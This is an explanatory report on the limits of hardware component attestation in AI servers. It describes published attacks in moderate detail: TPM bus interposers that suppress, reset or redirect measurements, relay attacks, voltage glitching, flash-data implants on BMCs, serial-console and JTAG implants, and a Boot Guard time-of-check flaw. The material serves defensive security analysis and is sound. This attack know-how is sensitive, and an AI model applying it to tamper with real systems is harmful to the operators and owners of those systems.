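# Hardware tampering that component attestation cannot detect

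## What component attestation proves about a server

In component attestation, a chip inside a computer proves its identity with a certificate and reports the state of its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, in a signed message. Data-center operators use it to check whether a server's parts are genuine and run the firmware their makers released. It is now common in the hardware companies use to train and run large AI models. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, supports it in its AI processors and in its recent network cards and switch chips.

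Some tampering leaves every attestation response correct. An attacker can solder an extra chip onto a board, tap the wires between two genuine chips, add a malicious circuit to a chip before it leaves the factory, or steal the key a chip uses to prove its identity. Most of these attacks require physical access to the hardware or access to its supply chain, so states are the attackers of most concern.

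### The server and its keys

A GPU server is built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI work. General-purpose processors run the operating system and send data to the GPUs, and network cards connect the server to the rest of its cluster. A baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the board, lets administrators restart, update and monitor the machine remotely. Many of these chips load their firmware from nearby flash memory chips. Buses, which are sets of wires, connect the chips. PCI Express carries the heavy traffic between processors, GPUs and network cards, while slower buses carry management messages and firmware. The boards also hold many simpler parts, such as voltage regulators and connectors.

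Attestation relies on an identity key, which is a private key inside a chip. The holder of a private key can produce digital signatures that anyone can check with the matching public key and nobody else can forge. During a factory step called provisioning, the chip receives or generates its identity key and gets a certificate, a signed statement that the chip is genuine and that the public key belongs to it. Makers usually use their most valuable key, the root key, to sign the certificate of an intermediate authority instead of device certificates. That authority signs the next certificate, and so on down to the device. Together, these certificates form a certificate chain.

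Attestation also relies on measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of firmware or configuration. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a very different hash. The root of trust, a small part of a chip or board, takes the first measurement, and the other checks depend on it working correctly.

Four standards turn these ingredients into a working check:

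- A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores measurements taken while the server starts and signs reports of them.
- The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is the common language in which devices inside a server authenticate, report measurements and set up encrypted sessions. The industry association DMTF maintains it and explains its design in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2024).
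- The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) derives a chip's keys from a secret unique to the device and from the firmware it booted. At each start the chip computes *s*₁ = *F*(*s*₀, *H*(firmware)), where *s*₀ is the device secret, *H* a hash and *F* a function that nobody can run backwards. Keys then come from *s*₁, and the next layer of firmware repeats the step. Altered firmware ends up with different secrets and cannot recover the original ones.
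- A platform certificate is a list of a machine's parts that the manufacturer signs and binds to the machine's TPM. The buyer compares it with the parts actually present.

### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, a network card for AI clusters, is a good example because NVIDIA documents both its certificates and its measurements.

The verifier, the program that runs the check, starts from a list of devices. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* shows such a list for a GB200 NVL switch tray, whose switch chips link the GPUs in a rack. One query to the tray's BMC returns five entries: the BMC, a processor, a programmable logic chip and two switch chips. The verifier queries the tray's TPM separately, through another interface.

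The verifier then sends the device a nonce, a random number used only once. The device must sign the nonce together with its measurements, so an attacker cannot replay an answer recorded when the device was healthy. On the switch tray the nonce is optional, and the BMC generates one if the caller leaves it out. A remote verifier that doesn't send its own nonce cannot tell a fresh answer from an old one unless it trusts the BMC.

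The network card returns a six-level certificate chain. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates*, the device image contains levels 1 to 3, and NVIDIA provisions level 4 during manufacturing and keeps it in write-protected memory. The card's root of trust and its privileged code generate levels 5 and 6 anew at each start. Level 5 carries a hash of the hardware configuration and the first piece of updatable firmware. Level 6 carries a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, and its private key signs the measurements. The upper levels therefore tie the card to NVIDIA, and the lower levels tie the current start to particular firmware. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes the same arrangement for the successor card.

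Next the verifier checks the certificate chain. In the procedure that DMTF summarizes, it confirms that each certificate refers to the one above it and carries a valid signature from it, that the root is one it already trusts, and that the issuer has revoked none of them. It also reads the validity dates, but these offer little protection. Most devices have no clock, so DMTF recommends dates from 1970 to 9999, and a stolen key therefore stays usable until the issuer revokes its certificate. Because certificates are public, anyone can copy a valid chain. The verifier therefore also needs the signature over the nonce, which only the holder of the level 6 private key can make.

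In the last step, the verifier checks each measurement against a reference manifest, a signed file of expected values from the manufacturer. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, the card reports hashes of two bodies of firmware, hashes of several sets of configuration data, version numbers, a hash of the hardware configuration and the status of debugging permissions. The expected value of every debugging bit is zero, so a card unlocked for debugging fails. The two firmware hashes in the level 5 and level 6 certificates should also appear among the measurements, so the verifier can cross-check them.

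GPUs are attested in much the same way. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes how software on the server collects evidence from the GPU and passes it to a verifier, which is either NVIDIA's cloud service or a local program. The verifier compares the evidence with signed reference values and uses a certificate revocation service to check whether the certificate behind those values is still valid.

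### What the check catches

A counterfeit card can copy a real card's certificates, but it cannot sign the nonce without an NVIDIA key. Altered firmware fails the hash comparison, provided that the hash covers it and an uncompromised root of trust computes the hash. These checks are a substantial improvement for operators, who could once only read the label on a part and can now demand a proof that is infeasible to forge without the key.

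Swapping one genuine part for another is harder to notice. A valid certificate chain shows that a genuine ConnectX-8 answered, but not that it is the card the operator bought. To recognize an individual card, the operator has to record the card's certificate on delivery or install its own certificate chain in one of the ConnectX-8's spare slots. Operators can't install their own chains on the separate root-of-trust chips on NVIDIA's boards. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) rules out attestation certificates from anyone but NVIDIA.

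Platform certificates are meant to close this gap for whole machines. The best public demonstration is a system that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built to check machines on delivery and during use, described in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Special Publication 1800-34; Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022). The project used laptops and servers from Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel, and Seagate hard drives that sign challenges and report their own firmware hashes. The tools read the manufacturer, model and serial number of each part and compared them with the signed list from the factory. A legitimate repair also produces a mismatch, and the owner then issues a supplementary certificate that records the change.

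Validation correctly failed when the team gave the Intel tools the parts list of a different machine, and again when they supplied a wrong platform certificate. In another test, they changed the virtual hardware of a virtual machine, and the monitoring software reported a component swap. The scanner also detected firmware changes, all of which were ordinary manufacturer updates. When the team removed the cover of an HP laptop, a cover sensor that is separate from attestation disabled the machine.

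All this is good evidence that the tools detect a mismatch between a machine and its record, but hardly any evidence that they would detect an attacker who makes the two match. Diamond and colleagues call their analysis "neither a comprehensive test of all security components nor a red-team exercise", and they simulated the swaps without using hostile hardware. A serial number is not a secret, so where a part has no key of its own, a substitute that returns the same model and serial number passes the comparison. The guide describes DICE and SPDM as future ways to give more parts a cryptographic identity.

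### Four assumptions behind a passing result

NVIDIA now claims less about what passing attestation proves. In version 2.0 of its attestation guide, which its *Document Revision History* dates to January 2025, NVIDIA said a pass gave assurance that the platform "is not being tampered with". In version 5.0, from March 2026, it says a pass assures only that the device or platform is not misconfigured and runs the expected software or firmware. The later wording is the accurate one. Correct signatures and hashes show that nobody has tampered with a server only if four further assumptions hold, and a different kind of tampering breaks each one.

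| Assumption | Tampering that breaks it |
| --- | --- |
| The verifier challenges every part that matters | An implant: hardware secretly added to spy on the server or change its behavior |
| The identity key exists only in the genuine part | A key stolen during provisioning or extracted from a chip, then used in a counterfeit |
| The measurements cover everything that shapes behavior | A hardware Trojan: a malicious circuit built into a chip during its design or manufacture |
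| The part that answered is the part in use, over honest wires | An interposer: a device placed in the path between two chips. Also a part swapped after the check |

Component attestation can miss an implant that is not on the device list. DMTF suggests that a verifier issue a warning about any component that does not support SPDM. That helps with known parts that lack SPDM support, as many do, but an implant soldered across two wires need not appear on any bus as a device, and then the verifier has no component to warn about. The standard also allows simple components to return measurements without a signature, and leaves it to the operator's policy whether to accept them.

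The protocol cannot establish that a key exists in only one place, which depends on the factories and on the chip's physical defenses. DMTF prefers chips that generate their own keys, so that the private key never leaves them. Other chips get a key from outside and are in an open state until then, so DMTF says that the supply chain and the factory "must be highly secure". In the chain that NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) sets out for its switch trays, each manufacturing facility has its own authority that certifies devices directly. An attacker who controlled one of these authorities could presumably produce certificates that every verifier would accept until NVIDIA revoked them. DMTF also notes that a device signs a reply to any well-formed challenge, and that someone with physical access can exploit this to extract the key from the chip, for instance by observing the chip while it signs.

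The code and circuits that compute and sign the measurement hashes belong to the trusted computing base, and DMTF states that a compromise there "is undetectable". A Trojan circuit in a network card leaves the firmware file unchanged, so the hash is correct and the signature is genuine. The "hardware configuration" entry in the ConnectX-8's report does not verify the circuit either, because a chip can only hash data that it can read. DMTF's examples of such data are fuse settings and strap configuration, meaning switches that the factory or the board sets permanently.

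Some values that a device reports have no reference to be compared with. The ConnectX-8 reports a second hardware hash that is specific to the individual card, and NVIDIA leaves it out of the reference manifest. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* likewise covers only values that stay the same across machines and configurations. An operator could record the individual values on delivery and watch for later changes, but this would not reveal earlier tampering. Some devices also cannot recompute their measurements on request. They report the values from their last restart, which would not reflect any change made to running firmware since then.

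The attestation protocol's most explicit assumption is that someone else secures the wiring. DMTF's threat model excludes the limitations of the physical channel, whether PCI Express or a slower bus. Attestation messages are designed to survive an untrusted path. On NVIDIA's switch tray, for example, the BMC collects and forwards the signed answers, and the signatures make it hard for the BMC to alter anything unnoticed. But an attacker's device can forward them too. The nonce shows only that the genuine chip answered recently, not where it is. A false card in the server could pass each challenge to a real card elsewhere and return the valid reply. An interposer on the bus could let the attestation through untouched and then read or change the ordinary traffic.

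The same problem arises when one chip attests for another. On the switch tray, a separate root-of-trust chip measures the flash memory that holds the BMC's firmware. Its signature covers the flash contents, but what the BMC executes also depends on its connection to the flash. SPDM can reduce this problem by following the attestation with an encrypted session whose setup is signed with the identity key, so a device in the middle can read only ciphertext. This protects only links where both chips support it and the operator has turned it on.

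## Which attacks cryptography between chips can stop in principle

Many parts on a server board cannot take part in an encrypted session. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a survey of attacks on circuit boards, explains how this limits what cryptography can protect. A processor and a network card can authenticate each other and encrypt their traffic. A processor can also check signed data from a memory chip that does no cryptography of its own. But voltage regulators, push-buttons and fan control circuits have no keys and no way of using them, so a processor cannot verify their signals.

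The survey covers more than fifty real and proposed attacks and sorts them into six classes by the design failure that lets each one work.

| Failure in the design | Example | What stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored code or data goes unchecked | A BMC runs whatever firmware its flash chip holds | Checking a signature before running the code |
| Secrets leave a chip unencrypted | An attacker reads disk encryption keys off the wires between a TPM and a processor | Encryption |
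| A part goes unauthenticated | A rogue hard-disk controller alters data as it writes them | Certificates and challenges |
| Data entering a chip go unchecked | An interposer replaces a TPM's random numbers with numbers the attacker knows | Integrity checks on each message |
| Untrusted peripherals go unrestricted | An implant types commands into an administrator console that has no password | Passwords and limits on memory access |
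| None: such a design cannot help | A tracking beacon draws power from the board and does nothing else to it | Inspection or electrical monitoring |

Component attestation addresses only unauthenticated parts and unchecked firmware, so a server could pass attestation on every chip and still be vulnerable to the other four classes of attack.

### How many attacks are out of reach

Harrison and colleagues summarize the attacks in a table of 39 rows, some of which group several related attacks. Seven rows fall entirely in the class that cryptography cannot help with, and two more fall partly in it. The attacks in this class include beacons and hidden microphones, taps on analog video, devices that destroy a board with high voltage, and copper traces that a malicious manufacturer has made too thin to last. In one experiment, researchers added a resistor, a capacitor and a transistor to a fan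 controller. After the circuit had run for a while, the extra parts grounded an input and the fan stopped.

So roughly three quarters of the rows describe attacks that a better design or a more careful implementation would have stopped. That proportion says little about how often an operator would meet each kind. Ten rows concern the first two generations of Microsoft's Xbox game console, where the attackers were mostly hobbyists. Another nine concern implants from a leaked catalog of the US National Security Agency, or reconstructions of them, and three of those nine are out of reach. One row has no class at all. It is the spy chip that Bloomberg reported on server boards in 2018, and Harrison and colleagues consider the published details too thin to analyze. (Harrison works for Bloomberg L.P.)

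For an AI developer, the effects of the attacks matter more than their number. The attacks that cryptography between chips cannot prevent mostly sabotage equipment, reveal its location or pick up sound and analog signals. Stealing model weights requires getting digital data out of the machine, and encryption between chips can protect that data on the wires. If a wire carries only encrypted and authenticated traffic, the protection does not depend on how large an implant on it is or whether it is buried between the layers of the board. Inspection, by contrast, has to find the implant, and Harrison and colleagues think too little is known about how well it does so.

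### The chip package as the boundary

All of this assumes that the inside of a chip is safe from someone who can only tamper with the board. Harrison and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that altering a chip takes more expensive equipment and more work. The features an attacker must change on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip, so a soldering iron and a microscope can be enough. Altering a chip takes equipment such as a focused ion beam. It also takes far more reverse engineering, because a board has tens to thousands of components and a chip may have more than a billion transistors.

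They concede that highly critical systems need more than this, because chip tampering becomes a realistic threat when the attacker is a state. It needs its own defenses, since cryptography offers no protection from a malicious circuit inside a genuine chip. They would still secure the board first, because the operator needs chip-level defenses in any case and an attacker who can no longer get in through the wires has to tamper with a chip, which is harder.

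Harrison and colleagues' main evidence that the approach works is the Xbox. The first console sent its initial boot code and a decryption key between chips unencrypted, and hackers read both off the board. For the Xbox 360, Microsoft moved the boot code into the processor. Hackers then pulsed the processor's reset line too briefly to restart it but long enough to corrupt a comparison of two hashes, which let altered software pass the check. Microsoft needed several hardware revisions to end these attacks. For the Xbox One, it treated every exposed pin on the board as a way in and kept the console's secrets in a coprocessor, where no other circuit on the chip could read them. Harrison and colleagues knew of no successful tampering attack on that console.

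At a conference in early 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss, which TechSpot described as the first public, reproducible breach of the Xbox One's hardware defenses. It uses voltage glitching, in which the attacker briefly collapses a chip's supply voltage so that the processor skips or garbles an instruction. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), Bliss needs two precisely timed glitches in succession, one to skip the loop that sets up memory protection and one to disrupt a copying operation so that the processor jumps to data the attacker controls. Gaasedelen could then run unsigned code at every level and reach the security processor, which allowed games and firmware to be decrypted. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because it is in boot code fixed in the silicon.

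For the attack, Gaasedelen had to build tools to follow what the chip was doing. Finding the right timing took from about 100,000 to millions of reboots, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that the attack works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use.

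Bliss weakens the survey's best example, the Xbox One, but doesn't refute its argument. Harrison and colleagues count glitching as a board-level attack that designers must plan for, such as by repeating critical checks after random delays and filtering the power supply inside the chip. The Xbox One held out for more than a decade against people with physical access to the console, but Microsoft had only aimed to make an attack cost more than several video games, and frontier model weights are worth far more than that to a state.

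Gaasedelen got in by tampering with the power supply. This is also a problem for the idea of a boundary at the package, because the parts that supply power are among those that cannot authenticate themselves. Servers have voltage regulators close to every large chip. If a server chip's boot code had a similar weakness, an attacker could run one program while the chip reported the hash of another. Nobody has shown that Bliss works on a current AI server, and each chip would need its own attack. But a well-funded attacker could buy the same chip and do the slow search for the right timing in a laboratory.

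### When a genuine chip answers for another machine

Like a false card, a server whose software an attacker has replaced can relay challenges, in this case to the TPM of an untouched machine elsewhere. The server can then pass attestation even if that TPM works perfectly.

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) called this a cuckoo attack. The attack was possible because there was no standard way to establish trust in a particular machine's TPM. Parno used a formal model to identify several solutions but found none fully satisfying. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink et al., 2011) considered public kiosks, where strangers can easily tamper with the computer, and proposed checking that the TPM is physically close by.

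A data-center operator has an easier job than a kiosk user, because it can record which TPM belongs to which server. The platform certificates that Diamond and colleagues tested contain this information. A response from any other TPM then fails verification, wherever that TPM is. But this doesn't help if the attacker leaves the right TPM in place and sends it false measurements.

### Lying to the right TPM

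In many servers the TPM is a separate chip that cannot observe the startup process directly. It receives measurements of what the processor is running only as messages over a slow bus. It keeps these measurements in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. To add a measurement *m*, the TPM replaces the register's value *r* with *H*(*r* ‖ *m*), where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Malicious software that starts late therefore cannot erase its own measurement. Only a restart resets the register.

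This works well against software. An attacker with an interposer on the bus has at least three ways around it.

- **Suppression.** The attacker boots a malicious kernel, the core of the operating system. The program that loads the kernel measures it correctly and sends the hash, but the interposer drops that message and sends the hash of the legitimate kernel instead.
- **Reset.** The attacker lets the correct measurements through, then triggers the TPM's reset line while the processor keeps running. The registers return to their starting values, and the attacker fills them with the expected hashes. It also works the other way round: the processor restarts, the TPM doesn't, and an implant blocks the bus so that the old, healthy record stays in place.
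- **Redirection.** The interposer sends the real measurements to a second TPM, which can be an emulation in software, and feeds the expected ones to the genuine TPM. It then reconnects the genuine TPM. The processor got a reply to every command, so it has no sign that anything went missing.

Each time, the genuine TPM signs a false record with its own key. Adding false measurements to the true ones is not enough, because the register then holds a value that no verifier expects.

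These attacks are old and cheap. Harrison and colleagues trace the reset attack to Kauer's *OSLO* (2007). Kauer's remedy was to start measuring later, with a processor instruction that hands control to a small piece of trusted code. Other researchers then defeated this remedy with an implant that altered a harmless-looking bus message after the chipset's filter had let it through. *TPM Genie* (Boone, 2018) showed that an interposer could undermine remote attestation, the storage of secrets and the TPM's random numbers, and could trigger errors in the driver software on the processor's side. The abstract of an Open Source Firmware Conference talk, *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers* (2022), puts the equipment needed to attack a modern server at less than $30 and says such attacks are getting simpler as data-center servers become more modular.

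Gunthorpe (2018) pointed out in *Documenting the proposal for TPM 2.0 security*, a message to a Linux developers' mailing list, that the TPM's measurement registers were never meant to withstand physical attacks. The designers promised physical protection only for the private secrets inside the TPM.

### Binding the processor to its TPM

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, published *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* in May 2026 as a draft for public review. The draft proposes giving the processor its own identity and having it record which TPM it is talking to.

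The scheme starts with a root of trust, a circuit inside the processor's package. It uses DICE to derive a key whose certificate chain leads back to the processor's maker, and it measures the first firmware to run on the main cores. Those measurements never cross the board, so an interposer cannot intercept or alter them.

The firmware then reads the TPM's public identity key and records it in the root of trust. This changes the processor's own key and puts the TPM's identity into the matching certificate. If an attacker has substituted another TPM, the certificate contains the substitute's identity, so a remote verifier can detect the swap. Each later stage of startup that opens a new session compares the TPM's key with the one the previous stage passed on, which also exposes a swap made during startup.

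Next, the processor and the TPM open an encrypted SPDM session. If an interposer drops or changes a command, the firmware detects this and disables its current key until the next restart. Until then, the processor cannot use anything in the TPM that depends on the key, even if the TPM's registers hold the expected values.

Attacks that reset the TPM need a separate defense. Early in startup, the firmware creates a marker in the TPM that disappears whenever the TPM resets. Creating the marker requires the processor's current key, which the firmware replaces immediately afterwards. An attacker who later resets the TPM therefore cannot restore the marker without also restarting the processor.

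Finally, the verifier checks that both chips have valid certificates and uses the server's platform certificate or its own records to confirm that both belong to that server. To confirm that the answer is current, it can request a signature from a key that the TPM will use only for this processor running this firmware. The operator can also encrypt a secret so that only this pair of chips can recover it. This works well against relays, because a machine that only forwards challenges still can't read the secret. For hardware without SPDM support, the group offers a stopgap based on the TPM's older session protocol.

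The preferred arrangement, though, is to keep all measurements in the processor's own root of trust and not send them to the TPM, which implies that the bus is a bad way to carry them.

The draft leaves a good deal out of scope:

- attacks that open the package of the processor or the TPM, or interfere with signals inside either chip
- theft of the secrets from which the two chips derive their keys
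- interposers on the links between processors in a machine with several processor sockets
- attacks that read secrets from the processor's memory, either through a peripheral or from memory chips just after a shutdown
- unknown bugs in legitimate firmware
- denial of service

Many servers have two processor sockets, so omitting the link between them is a substantial gap. Excluding stolen secrets matters even more, because the whole scheme depends on those secrets staying private. An attacker who had the processor's device secret could calculate whatever key the verifier expects.

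### Servers as built

Engineers could design systems that prevent most of these attacks. The review by Harrison and colleagues is broad, and the remedies are mostly standard cryptography that commercial chips already support. But the review gives much less reason to think that servers already in use are protected, as Harrison and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the systems they reviewed either had no design of this kind or had one that was plainly inadequate against tampering with the board. They suspect that the makers never meant to resist such attacks, because the protection is expensive and few customers require it.

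Protection for the link between processor and TPM has developed slowly. The Trusted Computing Group's 2026 draft came nineteen years after Kauer's paper. The second version of the TPM standard offers encrypted and authenticated sessions, but they are optional, and Boone found in 2018 that almost no drivers used them. The group's two earlier guides, from 2023 and 2025, cover theft of the secrets that cross the bus, but not an attacker who also alters the processor's firmware. The 2026 draft does cover that attacker, but it carries a warning not to design products from it yet. Today's AI servers predate the draft, and presumably few of them bind the two chips as tightly as it describes.

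In the draft, the Trusted Computing Group also says that an attacker might be able to carry out an interposer attack remotely on some systems. The attacker would do this by gaining access to a programmable logic chip that already sits between the processor and the TPM as part of the normal design. The group thinks it reasonable to assume that a motivated adversary will get physical access at some point, because supply chains are so complex.

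Implementation mistakes are the other weak point. Harrison and colleagues attribute ten of their 39 rows to such mistakes, and an eleventh partly so. In these cases the designers tried to protect the system but got something wrong, such as using a hash comparison that took longer when more of an attacker's guess was correct. Microsoft could fix errors like that in the Xbox 360 because hackers published their attacks and sold kits for them, which showed it what to repair. A state that finds a similar mistake in a server has a strong reason to keep it secret, so the maker may keep shipping the flaw for years.

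## Laboratory implants on management controllers and flash memory

Between 2016 and 2019, a handful of researchers built hardware implants and published how they worked. Most of the implants used parts that cost a few dollars. The targets included a server's BMC, a firewall, a router, a laptop and some industrial controllers, but no AI server. The implants show what an added part can do to a computer whose own chips and stored firmware are genuine.

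### Why attackers want the BMC

A BMC runs whenever a server has power, even if the server itself is off, because one of its jobs is to switch the server on. *Modchips of the State*, a December 2018 conference talk by the security researcher Trammell Hudson, describes how it connects to the rest of the server. The BMC has its own network port and can also share the server's main one. It can emulate a USB drive to install an operating system on the server. It connects to the PCI Express bus so that it can show the server's screen remotely, and this connection can give it direct access to main memory. It can typically also rewrite the flash chip that holds the main processor's firmware, and in some designs it can reach the TPM.

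NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's offensive security researchers took over a widely used BMC through software flaws, changed the server's boot settings and got a command line on its operating system without a password. They also used the BMC to write to the main processor's flash and turn off Secure Boot, the feature that blocks unsigned boot software. An implant that controls the BMC can therefore reach the rest of the server without tampering with the main processor itself. NVIDIA's DGX H100 AI servers also rely on BMCs.

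### Changing firmware as the BMC reads it

Hudson's implant attacks the connection between the BMC and its flash chip. Bloomberg's allegations about spy chips on Supermicro boards, published two months before the talk, prompted the work. The BMC reads its firmware over the Serial Peripheral Interface (SPI), a bus with separate wires for commands, data, timing and chip selection. On the Supermicro board, the implant replaces a small resistor on the wire that carries data from the flash to the BMC.

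That position has only two contacts, so the implant has no power supply and no access to the timing signal or the addresses that the BMC requests. Hudson's design recovers the timing from the shortest gaps between changes in the data, and finds its place in the firmware by recognizing distinctive headers. It can change the data only by breaking the connection, which turns a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1.

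Under that restriction, most of the firmware is hard to alter usefully. The compressed parts look like random noise, and clearing bits there would just corrupt them. But the flash also has a settings area of about 3 megabytes that is mostly empty. Empty flash reads as all 1s, so the implant can create any file there by clearing the right bits. Hudson had it insert a short network setup script, which the BMC ran during startup.

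Hudson gave the live demonstration in an emulator. On real hardware the implant worked about one time in eight, and even in the emulator it worked only two times in three. Failures didn't usually crash the BMC, which Hudson considered good for concealment because it makes affected machines harder to identify. The prototype was slightly larger than the resistor and depended on an external programmable logic chip. Hudson estimated that about a hundred small processor cores would fit in the resistor's footprint, which answers the objection about size but not the one about power.

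The implant alters data after they leave the flash chip, so reading the chip offline shows only genuine firmware, and replacing the chip doesn't remove the implant. A probe on the bus would miss the change unless it touched the contacts of the baseboard management controller (BMC), on the far side of the implant. A separate root-of-trust chip that hashes the flash directly would therefore sign a correct measurement. If the BMC did the hashing itself, it would hash the altered data, but the maker has no reference value for that hash because the altered area holds settings that differ from machine to machine.

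### Typing at a serial console

Hudson also pointed out a much easier attack through the BMC's serial console, a text connection for engineers. Once the BMC had started, it printed a message on the console, and anyone who then pressed Enter got a command line with full privileges and no password. An implant on the console's wire would only need to send keystrokes to get the same access. Hudson used an oscilloscope to find the console on another major maker's server board, and it worked the same way.

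In 2019, Monta Elkins of the security firm FoxGuard built an implant of this kind for a Cisco ASA 5505 firewall, chosen because it was the cheapest on eBay. Elkins took the microcontroller from a $2 hobbyist board. According to Mayersen, in *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*, the soldering tool cost $150 and the microscope $40, so the total was $192.

Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019) describes the chip as 5 millimeters square and placed just in front of the serial port. When the firewall starts, the chip poses as an administrator who has plugged in a computer. It triggers password recovery and creates a new administrator account, which it can use to allow remote access or switch off protections. Elkins thought the method could give full control of the system but didn't attempt it. Elkins could have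 hidden the chip under a metal shield on the board but left it in plain view to point it out on diagrams.

Attestation would find nothing wrong with the firmware in either case, because the chips are genuine, their firmware is what the maker released, and the firmware accepts the commands by design. Elkins's implant does add an account to the firewall's configuration. A measurement would reveal that account only if it covered the account list and the operator had recorded which accounts should exist. An administrator reading the list might also notice it.

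### Debug ports and expansion slots

FitzPatrick's 2016 conference paper *The Tao of Hardware, The Te of Implants* describes five implants and puts the cost of each at a few dollars. That figure is slightly low for two of them, which use a $15 chip and a $20 adapter.

Two of the five use JTAG, a debug port through which engineers can read and change a running processor's memory. In one, a microcontroller of a type found on hobbyist boards costing under $5 replayed recorded debug commands to a small Intel processor. The commands altered the login program in memory so that it let a user in. The implant got no feedback, so FitzPatrick had to work out beforehand exactly where in memory the program would be. In the other, FitzPatrick hid the same device inside the blank cover of an expansion slot on a Phoenix Contact industrial controller. Pushing in the cover pressed spring-loaded pins against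 the debug contacts. Five seconds later, the implant switched on one of the controller's outputs while the controller kept running its normal program.

A third implant combined a $2 microcontroller with a $1 radio inside Siemens industrial controllers. It sat on the wires between the processor and the relays that drive machinery, so a radio command could switch the relays in a way the software could not detect.

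The $15 chip plugged into a router's internal PCI Express slot and reported itself as a disk controller. The router's operating system gave it direct access to memory, which let FitzPatrick alter the running kernel. In the demonstration, a separate computer controlled the chip over USB. The $20 adapter connects a display to a USB-C port. An attacker could replace the firmware on its microcontroller without opening the case and make the adapter act as a keyboard.

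Attestation could detect some of these implants but not all of them. A debug implant changes memory after startup, so startup measurements stay correct. But if the chip reports its debugging status, as the ConnectX-8 does, the open debug port would make the chip fail attestation. The false disk controller is easier to catch because it appears on the bus as a device, and a verifier could reject any device missing from its list. The display adapter also appears as a device, but one that identifies itself as a keyboard may not look suspicious. The relay implant would not appear in any measurement.

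### A hidden channel through a network card

Many network cards have a side connection to the BMC so that the two can share a port. Kudelski Security's *Build Your Own Hardware Implant* (2018) shows what an implant could do with this connection. The team attached a HydraBus, a small electronics lab tool, to the System Management Bus of an ordinary Intel network card, a slow bus that needs only two signal wires and an alert line.

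The tool sent packets that a traffic capture on the host computer did not show. It could also set the card's filters to divert chosen incoming packets away from the host, or to copy them while the host still received them. In one test it captured a network management query, including the text string that serves as its password, and the host answered the query normally.

The team tested without a server board that had a BMC, and it first had to edit settings stored on the card to switch on the management bus. A server whose BMC already uses that bus would presumably not need this step. The team thought a microcontroller like the one Elkins later used could replace the lab tool, but didn't build that version. The more modern side connection uses about ten signals, which would make an implant much harder to fit.

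The channel carried only about 100 kilobits per second. At that speed, a terabyte of model weights would take about two and a half years to send, though a password or encryption key would take less than a second. The implant could capture traffic arriving from the network but not traffic the host sent, and it might have no way into the server's operating system. Kudelski Security judged the implant somewhat inefficient for the effort and thought that an attacker who wanted control of the whole machine would do better to modify the BMC's firmware.

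The Intel card is too old to support SPDM. A newer card that hashes its configuration might reveal the edited settings, but filters the implant sets while the card is running need not appear in any measurement. The switch at the other end of the cable still carries the hidden packets and can log them.

### Firmware that the processor reads twice

Intel's Boot Guard checks the signature on a computer's first firmware before the main processor runs it. According to HITB's *Now You See It* (2019), the abstract of a conference talk by Peter Bosch and Hudson, Boot Guard is supposed to withstand even physical tampering with the flash, but the speakers found a way around it.

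The safe procedure is to copy the firmware into protected memory, check the copy and run that same copy. Boot Guard did this indirectly, as Bosch explains on pbx.sh. Main memory doesn't work yet at this point in startup, so the processor uses its cache, a small fast memory on the chip. Reading the firmware to check it also loads it into the cache, and the processor runs it from there. But a later step turned the cache off while this code was still running, so the processor fetched its next instructions from the flash again without checking them. Bosch found the mistake by watching the bus for addresses that the processor read more than once.

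For the attack, Bosch wired a programmable logic chip and a second flash chip into a Lenovo T460 laptop. After the signature check, the logic chip switched the processor to the second flash, which held malicious code. That code took control before the processor had locked most of its sensitive settings, so it could install a lasting backdoor. It then read from an address that signaled the logic chip to stop redirecting the processor, and the laptop finished starting normally.

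The TPM's registers still held the expected values, so attestation would have passed. The attack didn't touch the TPM or its bus, so an encrypted session between processor and TPM would not have stopped it. An offline read of the original flash would also have found no sign of tampering.

Hudson had discovered the flaw independently and helped turn the prototype into a device that clips onto the flash chip without cutting the selection wire. Hudson later built a fuller flash emulator, *spispy* (2019), for firmware development and security research. Its memory took about 50 nanoseconds to respond, but the bus allowed only about 25, so Hudson made it start each lookup before the whole address had arrived. The emulator worked on many laptops and desktops and a few servers, but did not yet support the flash commands of a server BMC that Hudson wanted to use it on. These tests of the emulator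 don't show that the Boot Guard attack worked on those servers.

Intel changed its reference firmware to move all code and data into main memory and then block access to the relevant part of the flash. *BootGuard TOCTOU*, an advisory from TianoCore, the project that maintains that firmware, rates the flaw as medium severity and says that exploiting it requires physical access.

Other chips have the same kind of weakness. ONEKEY's *Making TOCTOU Great again* describes an attack on the ESP32, a cheap microcontroller that runs code straight from flash. The researchers let the microcontroller pass its startup check, then switched it to a second flash chip and changed the text on a web page it was serving. The manufacturer recommended encrypting the flash, which ONEKEY considers only a partial fix.

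### What a signature check at startup stops

A BMC that checks a signature on its firmware before running it can detect changes made by Hudson's implant, as long as it runs the same copy that it checked. The implant has no signing key, so the check fails if the implant changes signed code.

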